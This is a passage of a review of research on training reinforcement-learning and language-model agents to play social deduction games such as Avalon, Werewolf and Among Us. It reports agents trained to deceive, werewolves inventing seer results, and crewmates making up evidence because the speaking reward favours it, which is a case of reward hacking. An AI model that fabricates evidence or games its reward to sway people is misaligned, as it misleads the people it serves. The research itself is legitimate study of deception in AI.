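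These results are less decisive than they appear. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.54 to 0.70 with the bonus and from 0.64 to 0.78 without it, and the score for counting alone lies inside both. The deception module predicted roles from what blue saw, but a separate network with its own weights chose blue's moves. The experiment therefore shows how well a network could identify roles from that information, but blue may not have acted on it.

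This may be one reason why deception helped red so little. On a scale from −10 for always losing to +10 for always winning, red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents but ended up equally successful. Without the bonus, red did not learn to hide its role, either because hiding is of little use in this game or because it is hard to discover by trial and error. The green soldier learned to hide its role, although it received no reward for doing so. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that looking green became dangerous because red had begun to imitate green.

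The designers discard the deception module after training, so the finished red agent no longer calculates what anyone believes about it and keeps only the habits it learned from the bonus.

A fixed bonus for deception is also a poor fit when a player needs to be recognized. A spy in Avalon wants to fool the Resistance but may gain if the other spy can predict their moves. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) replaced the bonus with a method that lets the agent learn which beliefs it should cause in others. A network estimates the agent's expected reward from its own situation and what each observer probably believes about its role. The program then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how the agent's next few actions would change those beliefs, and adjusts the policy towards actions that lead to beliefs with higher expected reward. The agent therefore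 learns to reveal its role when being recognized increases that reward.

They tested this method in Rescue the General and in a five-player version of Avalon without Merlin or talking. For comparison, they trained some agents with the earlier deception bonus and others with only the game's own rewards. The table gives win rates, with standard errors, for red and for the spy under each method.

| Training of the red soldier or spy | Rescue the General | Avalon |
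|---|---|---|
| Game rewards only | 10.1% ± 4.2 | 34.3% ± 3.2 |
| With deception bonus | 4.7% ± 1.1 | 24.3% ± 9.8 |
| Belief shaping, 1 step ahead | 18.5% ± 7.3 | 36.3% ± 11.0 |
| Belief shaping, 3 steps ahead | 20.5% ± 13.8 | 42.3% ± 8.8 |
| Belief shaping, 5 steps ahead | 6.6% ± 1.6 | 41.3% ± 3.9 |
| Same, 1 step, separate estimate for each observer | not tested | 55.7% ± 4.8 |
| Same, 3 steps, separate estimate for each observer | not tested | 50.7% ± 1.2 |

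Sane and colleagues conclude that the deception bonus does harm because an agent that hides at every step acts so cautiously that it gives itself away. The bonus did come last in both games, but it trailed ordinary training by only about one standard error in each, and they did not test the explanation separately. The evidence for separate estimates is much stronger. A spy whose training included predicting what each observer saw won 55.7% of the games, about 21 points more than a spy with ordinary training.

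Errors in the calculated belief can build up as an agent looks further ahead. If each step adds an error of at most ε to the logarithms of the estimated likelihoods, the belief after k steps can be wrong by as much as 2kε, summed over all roles. Sane and colleagues use this to explain the collapse at five steps in Rescue the General, where a soldier's narrow field of view makes it hard to estimate what others see.

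Even the best of these spies were far from perfect, since spies win this version of Avalon 70% of the time when both sides play optimally. They had trained alongside their opponents, so the method may work less well against opponents they haven't trained with. The calculation also assumes observers who follow Bayes' rule. The actual opponents may not, so a higher win rate does not prove that their suspicions changed as calculated.

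### Paying an agent to predict beliefs

A designer can also reward an agent for knowing what others believe, without requiring it to change those beliefs. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a game where everyone knows who is on which side but the location of a target is secret. Two cooperating agents and one adversary move around a plane with two landmarks, one of which is the target. The cooperating agents earn more when one of them is close to the target and the adversary is far from it. They receive a numerical clue to the target's location, but the adversary has to infer the location from their movements.

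Each agent's network has a layer that outputs the agent's beliefs, such as which landmark is the target, and is trained on the true answers. A second channel carries other information to the part of the network that chooses moves. Training penalizes overlap between the two, so the agent cannot easily bypass its stated beliefs. The agent also predicts the other agents' stated beliefs and gets a higher reward for more accurate predictions. The game's rewards do not affect the belief layer, so they cannot teach agents to state false beliefs to confuse one another.

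When all agents had the belief layer but none received the extra reward for predicting beliefs, the cooperating agents scored 2.21 on average and the adversary scored −15.17. Giving the reward only to the cooperating agents raised their score to 2.76 and lowered the adversary's to −17.78. Giving it only to the adversary raised the adversary's score to −14.01 and lowered the cooperating agents' to 1.64. Each cooperating agent drifted to its own landmark without the reward, but they sometimes swapped places when they received it. An adversary with the reward moved more quickly to a landmark.

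These are preliminary results from one small game, with five training runs per condition and the best settings for each. Oguntola and colleagues compared game scores but did not report how accurate the predictions became. An agent can also increase its reward by looking for situations in which other agents' beliefs are easy to predict. The researchers intended this, since it encourages agents to watch one another, but it means a higher score need not come from a better understanding of other minds. They did not test whether the same reward helps when the secret is a player's role.

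### Accusing by vote in Hidden Agenda

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) introduced a game much like Among Us but without talk. Four crewmates collect fuel cells and bring them to the middle of a two-dimensional map. One impostor, who knows everyone's role, can freeze crewmates for the rest of the game with a short-range beam. A vote begins when a crewmate outside the beam's range sees it in use, or after 200 time steps without a vote. The vote lasts 25 time steps, and at each step players see how everyone just voted and can change their own vote. This lets them communicate crudely, but only by accusing someone. A player with at least half of the votes at the end goes to jail.

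Every member of the winning side received +4 and every member of the losing side −4. Crewmates also received smaller rewards for collecting and delivering fuel, and the impostor for freezing crewmates. Ten training runs of a billion time steps each, using a standard reinforcement-learning agent, all produced an impostor that usually won by freezing the crewmates.

More varied behavior appeared only after Kopparapu and colleagues made two changes. They gave the true roles and the distances between players to the critic, the part of the program that estimates how well a game is going during training. They also trained the agent's memory to hold enough information for a small extra network to predict everyone's role, which is a belief reward in the form of a training target. Neither aid was available during the evaluation games. In five of the ten runs with both changes, the impostor again won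 by freezing. The crewmates won mostly by vote in three runs and mostly by finishing their task in the other two. Because both changes were made at once, it is unclear which one mattered.

They call these three outcomes equilibria, meaning only that training settled there. Once one side wins quickly, the other gets too little useful experience to find a counter-strategy.

Role prediction improved early in training in the runs that the crewmates came to dominate. Identifying the impostor sooner may have helped them win, but they may also have had more to learn from because they survived longer. By the end of training, the prediction error was similar in all ten runs, although the impostor dominated half of them. Crewmates with about the same information about roles in memory could therefore win or lose most of their games, depending on what both sides had learned to do.

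In the runs where crewmates won by finishing the task, they worked in two pairs, and partners tended to vote alike. People who play Among Us use the same buddy system, because a partner can report an attack. In one game Kopparapu and colleagues describe, the impostor fired at the pink crewmate and missed. The group could not tell which of the two had fired, and it jailed the crewmate. Later the impostor fired at the green crewmate and missed again. The green crewmate then voted against the impostor at almost every step until another player joined in and the impostor was jailed. The green crewmate's votes seem to have served as testimony that persuaded the other player, but this is the researchers' own reading of a single game.

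It is unclear how much the crewmates learned about impostors in general. The same five agents trained together throughout, and the same one was always the impostor. Colors changed from game to game, so the crewmates could not recognize the impostor by color, but they could have learned that agent's habits. A test with an unfamiliar impostor would have shown whether what they learned applied to other impostors.

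### Why honesty did not emerge

Players in Hidden Agenda could accuse each other but could not describe what they knew. *Machine Learning in a Social Deduction Game* (Aristi Reina, Issleib and von Stengel, 2026) uses Temple of Terror, a card game that lets players say a little more. Attackers try to uncover all the gold cards, while a smaller team of defenders tries to uncover two fire cards. Each round, players look at their own cards and declare what they have, truthfully or not. The player whose turn it is then chooses another player and uncovers one of their cards at random. In the version used in the paper, even the defenders do not know who their teammates are.

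Aristi Reina and colleagues trained an agent from the same family as DeepRole. It learns regrets with neural networks, but it has no built-in formula for beliefs. It chooses among seven ways of declaring its cards, such as telling the truth, hiding gold, hiding fire or saying nothing. The researchers tried several times to get truthful declarations to emerge from training and failed, even though attackers seemingly have good reason to be honest, because their teammates need to know where the gold is. The agents did best when the program forced attackers to tell the truth and let only defenders lie.

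They suggest two reasons. The first is that the agent saw a summary of the game that left out the order of events, so it may have lacked the information to judge who was trustworthy. But adding a record of past lies and declarations did not change the results. The second is that honesty only helps if the other players respond to it. An attacker gains nothing by telling the truth if the others ignore declarations, and the others gain nothing by listening if declarations are mostly uninformative. An algorithm that improves one player at a time can get stuck in this situation. Aristi Reina and colleagues found the same problem in a game with only three players, where simple learning rules sometimes settled on a worse plan for a team of two because neither teammate could improve it alone.

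Even with honesty imposed, the agents remained easy to exploit. As defenders, they won 57% of games against players who followed common rules of thumb, but only 31% against opponents trained specifically to beat them. As attackers, they won 39% and 26%, respectively.

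## How have language models been trained to win Werewolf?

DeepRole chose from a short list of moves, and the Temple of Terror agents had only seven ways of declaring their cards. Regret minimization needs such a list because it keeps a running total for every move. Werewolf has no fixed list of speeches, since a player can say anything, and two speeches with no words in common may serve the same purpose.

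A language model can produce a plausible speech for any situation, but it has habits that opponents can exploit. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to work out the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose a move. In all 100 games it correctly concluded that each move should have a probability of one third, yet it clearly favored rock, so an opponent who always played paper would beat it. Similarly, an untrained Werewolf agent tended to kill player 0 on the first night, when the werewolves know nothing about the other players. The other side could exploit this by protecting player 0.

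Two methods from 2023 and 2024 deal with these problems by training a small network to steer an unchanged language model, while two from 2025 train the language model itself.

### Choosing among a model's proposals

Xu, Yu and colleagues used a seven-player game with two werewolves, a seer, three villagers and a doctor, who protects one player each night. Each survivor speaks once a day, and dead players do not reveal their roles. Their agent makes a decision in three steps:

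1. A language model, GPT-3.5, sorts what the player has seen and heard into facts, likely truths and likely lies. It names the most likely role of every other player, rates how far to trust them, and cites its evidence.
2. The same model proposes three different actions. For speeches, the program asks for one proposal at a time and requests a new strategy each time.
3. A small neural network, the policy, chooses one of the three.

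Only the policy learns. It receives the situation and each proposed move as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and assigns higher probabilities to moves that suit the situation. Because it receives the moves as input, the list can change every turn.

The policy received +100 for a win and −100 for a loss, plus small bonuses such as +1 for voting for a werewolf. It trained against a varied population of players instead of only against itself. The population began with six untrained agents, each instructed to play in a certain style, such as a quiet werewolf who follows the majority or an aggressive one who accuses others. Earlier versions of the policy joined later. In each game, the current policy filled four seats and members of the population filled three, so the policy had to cope with unfamiliar teammates and opponents.

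Training corrected several bad habits. As a werewolf, the trained agent chose its first victim almost evenly from the possible targets. As the doctor, it protected itself on the first night 94% of the time, compared with 62% for the untrained agent. Protecting itself is the safest choice because any other player might be a werewolf. When two players claimed to be the seer, the untrained agent abstained from voting 69% of the time, even though at least one of them had to be lying. The trained agent abstained much less often.

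In a tournament with 100 games per pairing, the trained agent did better on both sides than four other language-model agents. When the trained agent played the werewolves, the other agents won 16% to 27% of games as villagers, while copies of the trained agent won 30%. The rules favor the werewolves; if all votes were random and the doctor never saved anyone, the villagers would win only 8% of games. Villagers depend on conversation because Werewolf has no missions to supply hard evidence, as Avalon does. Villagers won only 4% to 6% of games when Xu, Yu and colleagues prevented them from speaking.

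They also recruited 160 people. In the table, the seventh player joins either six copies of the trained agent or six humans. Each number is the win rate over 100 games, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

| Seventh player | With six agents, as villager | With six agents, as werewolf | With six humans, as villager | With six humans, as werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 25% | 61% | 29% | 54% |
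| Trained agent | 30% | 70% | 36% | 67% |
| Human | 28% | 67% | 38% | 66% |

The trained agent did about as well as the average participant, even though the human players knew which player was the AI.

These results don't show that training made the agent better at identifying werewolves, because Xu, Yu and colleagues measured wins, not role accuracy, and the role beliefs came from GPT-3.5, which did not change. An agent that acted directly on what it saw won 16% of its games as a villager. Asking the model to work out roles first raised this to 22%, and adding varied proposals and the policy raised it to 30%. Prompting the pretrained model to reason about roles therefore added 6 percentage points, almost as much as the 8 points from the later additions.

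Training helped villagers mainly by improving their votes and night actions. When the policy controlled only these and the language model spoke unaided, villagers won 28% of their games, close to the 30% they won when the policy also controlled their speeches. Werewolves gained about as much from better speeches as from better votes and kills. The policy also worked with a model it had not trained with, raising GPT-4's win rate as villagers from 23% to 35%. It had apparently learned which proposals tend to succeed, regardless of which model generates them.

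A gain from prompted role reasoning does not prove that agents acted on their beliefs. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, a separate program gave agents role probabilities in a nine-player game. The villagers' side then won 39.0% of 200 games, up from 20.5%, but the agents' actions matched the probabilities only about 21% of the time. Giving the probabilities to the werewolves alone helped the villagers more than giving them to the villagers alone. The probabilities may have changed play in some way other than by guiding whom agents suspected.

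### Choosing a discussion tactic

In *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to choose the purpose of a speech before the language model writes it. They used One Night Ultimate Werewolf, in which players may swap roles during the game's only night. They began by analyzing a tiny version with two werewolves and a robber.

The werewolves see each other at night. The robber may then become a werewolf by swapping cards with one of them, who unknowingly becomes the robber and joins the villagers' side. All three players then vote. The villagers' side wins if a werewolf dies, and the werewolves win if only the robber dies. If everyone gets one vote, nobody dies, and the analysis counts this as a draw.

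If the players cannot talk, there is an equilibrium in which the robber always swaps cards with one of the two werewolves, choosing each with equal probability, and then votes for that player. The two original werewolves vote for each other, because the swap puts them on opposite sides even though neither knows who lost the card. The player who was robbed gets two votes, and the robber, now a werewolf, always wins.

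With talk, Jin and colleagues suppose that both werewolves come to believe with probability α that the robber did not swap. For values of α between 1/4 and 1/2, they found an equilibrium in which each werewolf votes for the robber with probability

q = 1/(2α) − 1

Suppose the robber did not swap and votes for player 1. Player 2 also votes for player 1 with probability 1 − q, in which case the robber wins. Both werewolves vote for the robber with probability q², in which case the robber loses. Otherwise, each player gets one vote. Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, the robber's average result is 1 − q − q², and it is the same if the robber did swap. At α = 1/4 the robber always loses, and at α = 1/2 the robber always wins. The robber should therefore try to leave the werewolves evenly divided between "swapped" and "did not swap", whichever is true.

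This shows that beliefs can decide the game, but not how discussion could produce those beliefs. The werewolves know that the robber wants them to be undecided, so it is unclear why they should listen. If everyone ignores the discussion, the equilibrium without discussion still holds, and the robber wins every time in that equilibrium. Discussion can therefore only match or worsen the robber's result in this small game.

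For larger games, Jin and colleagues reduced speech to six tactics, which are honest and deceptive versions of evidence, accusation and defense. A language model first generates beliefs about everyone's role. A trained policy then picks a tactic, and the language model writes a speech to match. Playing new games during training would have been too slow, so they trained the policy on 1,800 speeches from 120 recorded games between copies of GPT-4. The training method, conservative Q-learning, estimates how good each tactic is in each situation and lowers its estimates for tactics that are rare in the records. The reward depended only on the result of the game.

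The recordings also show that GPT-4, even without training, tended to use deception when the rules called for it. It chose deceptive tactics for 75% of its speeches when it started as a werewolf and for less than 2% when it started as the seer.

In the three-player game, Jin and colleagues measured how much the players could gain in total if each switched to their best reply, which is zero at an equilibrium. For GPT-4, this total fell from 1.43 with simple prompting to 1.13 with the trained policy, which is still far from equilibrium. A low total does not necessarily reflect good judgment. Gemini had lower totals than GPT-4 because its two werewolves more often both voted for the robber, who then had no better reply.

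They then had teams of Gemini agents play a five-player version, repeating each evaluation 30 times. Villagers with the trained policy won 40% to 50% of games with an easy deal, depending on the opponent, and 33% to 43% with a harder deal, in which the robber had taken the werewolf's card. Villagers who stated their beliefs but did not choose a tactic won 22% to 27% with either deal. The policy helped werewolves less. Against the best villagers, it raised their win rate with the easy deal from 50% to 60%.

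In a test with random roles, they placed one agent among four others that had no tactics. The table gives that agent's win rate.

| How the agent chose its tactic | Four Gemini opponents and teammates | Four GPT-4 opponents and teammates |
|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 40% | 32% |
| At random | 37% | 32% |
| Language model chose | 62% | 37% |
| Trained policy chose | 70% | 50% |

With only 30 games, each number has a standard error of about 9 points, so the trained policy's advantage over the language model's own choice could be luck. No humans took part, and Jin and colleagues did not check whether the stated beliefs were correct. As in the earlier method, those beliefs came from a model that training had not changed.

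These scores come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early Gemini, which later models have long since surpassed. Methods that retrain the language model have replaced the design that kept it fixed.

### Sorting speeches into strategies

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, returned to the seven-player game but replaced hand-written tactics with ones that a program finds in the model's own speeches. This brought regret minimization back. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model with public weights, and repeated three steps:

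1. The model plays 1,000 games against itself and proposes three speeches whenever it has to speak. A program turns the speeches into embeddings and sorts those of each role into groups with similar meanings. At first there are three groups for werewolves and two for every other role, and each repetition adds one.
2. The program replaces speeches with these groups, so that "say something from group 2" becomes a move. This produces a simplified game with a fixed list of moves, which it solves approximately with a neural-network version of counterfactual regret minimization.
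3. The program looks up how well the group of each proposed speech did in the simplified game. It then fine-tunes the model with direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one.

The paper describes speeches with lower regret as preferable, but its formula gives better moves higher regret, so the description is probably a mistake.

In the first round, one group of speeches consisted of werewolves accidentally admitting their role. That group later disappeared, and new ones appeared in which werewolves defended a teammate or posed as the seer and invented results. The seer began asking all villagers to vote together against a suspect. But the simplified game sorts speeches into only three to five groups, so it leaves out much of the evidence villagers need to infer roles, such as exactly whom a player accuses and why.

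Unlike the two earlier studies, this one measured how accurately the agents predicted everyone's role before each vote. Agents from each round of training played 100 games against the final version.

| Round | Villagers: werewolves identified | Villagers: all roles | Villagers: wins | Werewolves: seer identified | Werewolves: all roles | Werewolves: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 60% | 18% | 61% | 74% | 54% |
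| 2 | 66% | 67% | 23% | 68% | 79% | 63% |
| 3 | 72% | 73% | 27% | 73% | 83% | 73% |

Training may have improved the models' beliefs about roles, since accuracy and wins rose together on both sides, but changes in the speeches could also explain the higher accuracy. Fine-tuning targeted the speeches rather than the predictions, and each version produced its own conversations. If the seer learns to report findings clearly, the other villagers will identify more werewolves even if they judge evidence no better. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to test every version on the same recorded games. They also give no separate accuracy for Llama before fine-tuning.

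In the simplified game, players gained 300 points for winning and lost 300 for losing, but villagers also gained 20 points for a correct vote and lost 20 for a wrong one. The rise in accuracy is therefore not evidence that rewarding wins alone teaches role inference, though other experiments have tested that directly.

Xu, Gu and colleagues also compared their final agent with the 2023 design by playing each against the final agent. The new agent won 73% of 100 games as werewolves and 27% as villagers, while the older one won 69% and 25%. The margins of error are around 10 points, so this is no clear improvement. Fine-tuning seemed to help. The fine-tuned agent won 70% and 30% after one round, while a version that followed the simplified game's solution without fine-tuning won 63% and 25%. The researchers did not test the agents with human players.

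### Learning from expert players

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first trained language models to imitate human players. Their nine-player game has three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a guard who protects one player each night, and a witch who has one healing potion and one poison. Seventeen experienced players annotated 331 games with the reasons for their actions, speeches and votes, including what they thought of each of the other players. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, on these records. The training included predicting everyone's role at the end of each day, so the models learned role inference directly from the true answers.

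Imitation has limits, because even experts make mistakes and a good move may come from a losing game. In the next stage, the model therefore played with and against a pool of other models, including GPT-4o and several fine-tuned ones. The researchers collected 12,000 desirable moves and 8,000 unacceptable ones, which they labeled in three ways:

- Fixed rules judged night actions and votes. A villager's vote that helped to eliminate a werewolf was desirable, and poisoning a villager was unacceptable.
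- Votes judged speeches. A werewolf's speech was desirable if the group did not vote the speaker out, and a seer's speech was unacceptable if more than half of the villagers voted against the seer.
- Another language model checked whether speeches contradicted the facts of the game.

The first two kinds of label act as belief rewards because they favor moves that fit the true roles or shift other players' votes. Training then used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which makes desirable moves more likely than before training and unacceptable ones less likely. KTO suits Werewolf, where players cannot repeat a speech, because it can learn from a single move, while direct preference optimization needs two alternatives for the same moment.

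The 72-billion-parameter model played 100 games against each opponent, half on each side. It won 65% of its games against GPT-4o, 62% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 58% against the imitation-only model of the same size and 51% against the smaller imitation-only model. GPT-4o had been one of its training partners, so the 65% win rate does not show how it handles unfamiliar opponents.

Ye and colleagues used the smaller model to test whether training with varied partners helps. Training only against copies of the imitation-only model taught it to beat that one kind of opponent, and it won 62% of its games against the imitation-only model but 44% against GPT-4o. After training against the pool, it won 52% against the imitation-only model and 63% against GPT-4o. Labels based only on which side won produced a weaker player than labels for individual moves.

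The large model lost its advantage over GPT-4o when the guard was replaced by a hunter, who can shoot another player on leaving the game. With this change, it won only 46% of its games against GPT-4o. The human records it was trained on included the hunter, but the preference stage did not, so some of what it learned in that stage probably applied only to the original roles.

The human opponents were 14 players who had each played more than 1,000 games. Teams of the model won 5 of 10 games as villagers and 7 of 10 as werewolves. An evenly matched team would win at least 12 of 20 games about a quarter of the time, so this result is compatible with equal strength. In 30 games that mixed people and models, the model's win rate was 61.8%, compared with an average of 54% for the humans, but the margin of error was 8.3 points. Players asked to identify each participant as human or AI were right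 about this model 48.9% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the imitation-only model and 76.6% for GPT-4o. So the model had learned to sound human mostly by imitation.

Unlike the researchers in the other studies, Ye and colleagues also gave every model the same 51 recorded human games, none of them from the training set, and compared the models' judgments with those of the human players.

| Player | Correct about a player's side | Votes for a werewolf | Abstentions |
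|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, before game training | 63.9% | 66.5% | 0.4% |
| After imitation | 79.3% | 71.1% | 5.8% |
| After imitation and KTO | 78.4% | 73.8% | 1.5% |
| Humans | 76.1% | 76.7% | 4.8% |

The original model's accuracy of 63.9% is weak, because a villager in a nine-player game who calls everyone else good is right about 5 of 8 players, or 62.5%. Imitation raised accuracy by 15 points. No version of the model could influence these games, so teammates speaking more clearly cannot explain the improvement. Some of it may come from learning the vocabulary. Expert players use terms such as "goldwater" for someone the seer has cleared, and a model that hasn't learned the term misses that evidence.

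The preference stage did not improve role identification. Accuracy at judging sides fell slightly, and a score that combines missed werewolves with false accusations stayed at 0.734. Votes for werewolves rose by 2.7 points, but with 484 votes in the test, this could be chance. The drop in abstentions was clearer. The human players judged sides slightly less accurately than either trained version but voted for werewolves more often.

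## Can a model learn to listen and speak in Among Us?

The Werewolf methods scored a speech by later events, such as how the group voted or who won. Several players speak before each vote, so the vote alone is not enough to tell which of them changed anyone's mind. Sarkar and colleagues built a version of Among Us that measures the crewmates' suspicions after every message. They used these measurements to train a language model to listen and speak, without using any records of human play.

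### The game as text

The standard game has four crewmates with four tasks each, one impostor, and a two-by-two grid of rooms. At every step, a program gives each player a short text with the room they are in, who else is there, who is coming or going, and the legal moves, such as walking north, waiting or reporting a body. The impostor can fake a task by standing still, because doing a task looks exactly like waiting. In meetings, messages can have at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words), enough for an accusation and perhaps one piece of evidence.

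All players are versions of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Most language models process the whole preceding text for every new word, so they slow down as the text grows. RWKV keeps a summary of fixed size, so each new word takes the same amount of computation. This matters because one player's record of a game is often tens of thousands of tokens long.

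During a meeting, the program measures the crewmates' suspicions from the probability that the model gives to each possible vote, rather than from written answers. If the model gives "vote for Green" a probability of 50%, the program counts this as a 50% belief that Green is the impostor. On their conference poster, Sarkar and colleagues call this probability a proxy for belief.

### What the training rewards

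The basic reward is +1 for winning and −1 for losing, with extra rewards for completing tasks, so it carries little information about any one vote. Suppose three crewmates and the impostor are alive. Two of the crewmates vote at random for anyone but themselves, and the impostor votes for one of those two. Even if the third crewmate votes for the impostor, the group ejects the impostor in only 4 of 9 cases. A crewmate can also vote for an innocent player and win because the others vote out the impostor. The reward is even less informative about a single message among thousands of moves and words.

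A second term keeps the model close to ordinary English. For each token the trained model produces, the program looks up how likely the original RWKV was to produce it, and subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalty = 0.05 × ln(probability after training ÷ original probability)

If training raises a word's probability from 1% to 50%, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 50, or about 0.2. The paper's formula has the opposite sign, which would reward drift, but its text describes a constraint.

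The third term, the listening loss, uses the survey and the true answer, which the crewmates never see during play:

listening loss = −ln(probability given to the true impostor)

Training lowers a crewmate's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the true impostor. The loss is 1.61 at a probability of 0.20, 0.69 at 0.50, and 0.11 at 0.90. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the evidence points to Blue, but Blue is the impostor in 60% of such cases and Orange is in the rest, a model that gives Blue 60% and Orange 40% has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives Blue 90% and Orange 10% has an average loss of 0.98. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each player is actually the impostor.

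There is no correct answer for what to say, so Sarkar and colleagues reward a message for its effect. The program adds up the living crewmates' beliefs in the true impostor before and after the message, and the speaker earns the difference:

speaking reward = sum of beliefs after − sum of beliefs before

Suppose three living crewmates suspect the true impostor with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. One of them says they saw the impostor leave the room where the body was, and the probabilities become 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30. The sum, which includes the speaker's own belief, rises from 0.75 to 1.40, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.65. Repeating something everyone already accepts brings no reward, and turning suspicion on an innocent player usually makes the reward negative.

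Speaking well in this sense depends on listening well. For example, a listener might find three suspects equally likely, and an accusation might raise the accused player's probability by 0.30 and lower each of the others by 0.15. A speaker who accuses at random is right one time in three, so its average reward from that listener is 1/3 × 0.30 − 2/3 × 0.15 = 0. A speaker who is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

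Impostors train with the speaking reward reversed. If an impostor speaks next and the sum falls from 1.40 to 1.10, the impostor earns 0.30.

### Which parts of the training mattered

To compare the loss terms, Sarkar and colleagues varied the training of all but one of the crewmates. The remaining crewmate and the impostor used a model trained only with the listening loss. When the other crewmates used the original RWKV model, the crewmates won fewer than 20% of their games, and a version with 7 billion parameters did only slightly better.

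Reinforcement learning without the listening and speaking terms raised the win rate well above that of either original model, but the crewmates still could not identify the impostor. Even crewmates trained from the listening-only model, which could identify the impostor, quickly lost that ability and came to vote for every player with equal probability. They had presumably learned to move and work more effectively instead. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also found outcome-only rewards unreliable across six games, so the problem is not confined to one small model.

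Adding the listening loss produced another large increase in wins, and adding the speaking reward produced a smaller one. The model trained with the complete method won about twice as many games as the one trained with reinforcement learning alone, and more than three times as many as the original 7-billion-parameter model.

The speaking reward may have added little because the listening loss had already improved the messages. The same network predicts the impostor and writes the speeches. Crewmates trained with the listening loss often shared their suspicions without being rewarded for it, so more accurate suspicions made their messages more useful.

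It is also unclear how much of the last gain came from the speaking reward. Sarkar and colleagues weighted the listening loss at 0.1 in runs without the speaking reward and 3.0 in runs with it, because other settings made training unstable. This thirtyfold increase in the weight of the most important term could explain part of the small improvement.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a reward for influence more directly in *The Stackelberg Speaker*. They left the model that plays the game unchanged and trained a second model only to reword its speeches. A larger model estimated how the next player would respond, and a rewording received a higher reward if it made helpful replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. In Werewolf, this raised a simple agent's overall win rate from 35.0% to 39.7%, and that of Xu, Gu and colleagues' agent, which sorts speeches into strategies, from 38.6%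 to 44.7%. These gains cannot come from better role inference or night actions, since only the wording of the speeches changed.

### Impostors that adapt

The opponent in the first comparison was weak because the listening-only model had never learned which moves help an impostor win. Sarkar and colleagues therefore ran several rounds of self-play, training new impostors against the latest crewmates and new crewmates against the latest impostors. In each round they tracked the current crewmates' win rate against an impostor trained to beat them, and the win rate of crewmates trained to beat the current impostor. A wide gap between the two rates would mean that at least one side was easy to exploit.

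The gap narrowed after a few rounds, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56 across training runs. This is a better result than in Temple of Terror, where the agents remained easy to exploit. It resembles an equilibrium only in that training this way did not produce a much better counter-strategy. A larger model or a person might still find one, and the crewmates never played with people.

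The win rate also includes both wins by vote and wins by finishing the tasks. Crewmates won less often when they had more tasks, which suggests that some of their wins came from finishing tasks rather than from discussion. They won more often in larger groups, because a larger group can survive a wrong vote. Both patterns also held in games with task and player counts that did not occur in training.

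The retrained impostors imitated the crewmates' way of speaking and answered accusations by accusing someone else. Untrained impostors also did this after strong crewmates had spoken, but less often. Language models tend to continue the pattern of earlier text, so an impostor may accuse someone simply because everyone else just did. The crewmates sometimes believed these accusations, because those who had not seen the killing tended to support other players' claims.

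### The convention of silence

When all crewmates learned at the same time, they sometimes developed a private convention. In one, each crewmate produced a blank line instead of a message, so only the impostor spoke, and everyone voted for the speaker. In another, the crewmates all waited in the starting room, then either witnessed the killing or voted for whoever had walked out. Both conventions won almost every game in the first round of self-play, but they would fail if the impostor knew about them or if a crewmate was unfamiliar with them.

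Like the password in Carminati and colleagues' theory, the convention of silence exposes opponents whose strategy is fixed in advance, such as an impostor that does not learn. Crewmates using this convention would score almost perfectly on the survey while ignoring everything that had happened on the ship.

Sarkar and colleagues solved the problem by freezing one crewmate, which used the listening-only model throughout training. This crewmate keeps talking, so voting for whoever speaks will often eject an innocent player. For example, if the impostor has killed one of the three learning crewmates, each of the remaining two hears two speakers, the frozen crewmate and the impostor. In the first stage of training, these two speakers used the same model, so general style could not give the impostor away either.

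The speaking reward also counts the belief of the frozen crewmate, who responds only to the kinds of messages it learned to interpret earlier. A private code would not change its belief, so the others have a reason to keep speaking English. Silence would still have some advantage, because the convention would narrow three suspects down to two, but freezing one crewmate was enough to keep the others speaking English in these experiments.

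Two further failures affected the players' language. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the players began to produce random tokens after a few rounds and stopped improving. In other runs, they produced the tokens for game moves during meetings. Each move is a single token, and training that made these tokens more likely during play also made them more likely in discussion. Sarkar and colleagues corrected this by also training the model to predict the next description it would receive from the game.

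As a side effect, that remedy made messages resemble the game's own descriptions. For example, one crewmate said "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" about the room where the body was. This sounds like a witness report, whether or not the speaker saw anything.

### Crewmates who invent evidence

Trained crewmates often made up evidence against the player they wanted to eject. In one sample game, Yellow found Purple's body in room (2,0). Green then said that the body was in room (1,0) and that Red had killed Blue. Green had both the room and the victim wrong, and Blue was alive and in the meeting. Blue, who had been unsure, spoke next and accused Red. Red was in fact the impostor, and the crewmates won.

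The speaking reward favors such inventions because it depends only on whether listeners' belief that the true impostor is guilty rises. It gives crewmates a reason to accuse the right person, but not to be truthful about their evidence. In the earlier calculation, a speaker who was right 60% of the time earned 0.12 from each listener. If an invented sighting shifts a listener's belief twice as much as a bare accusation, the same speaker earns 0.24.

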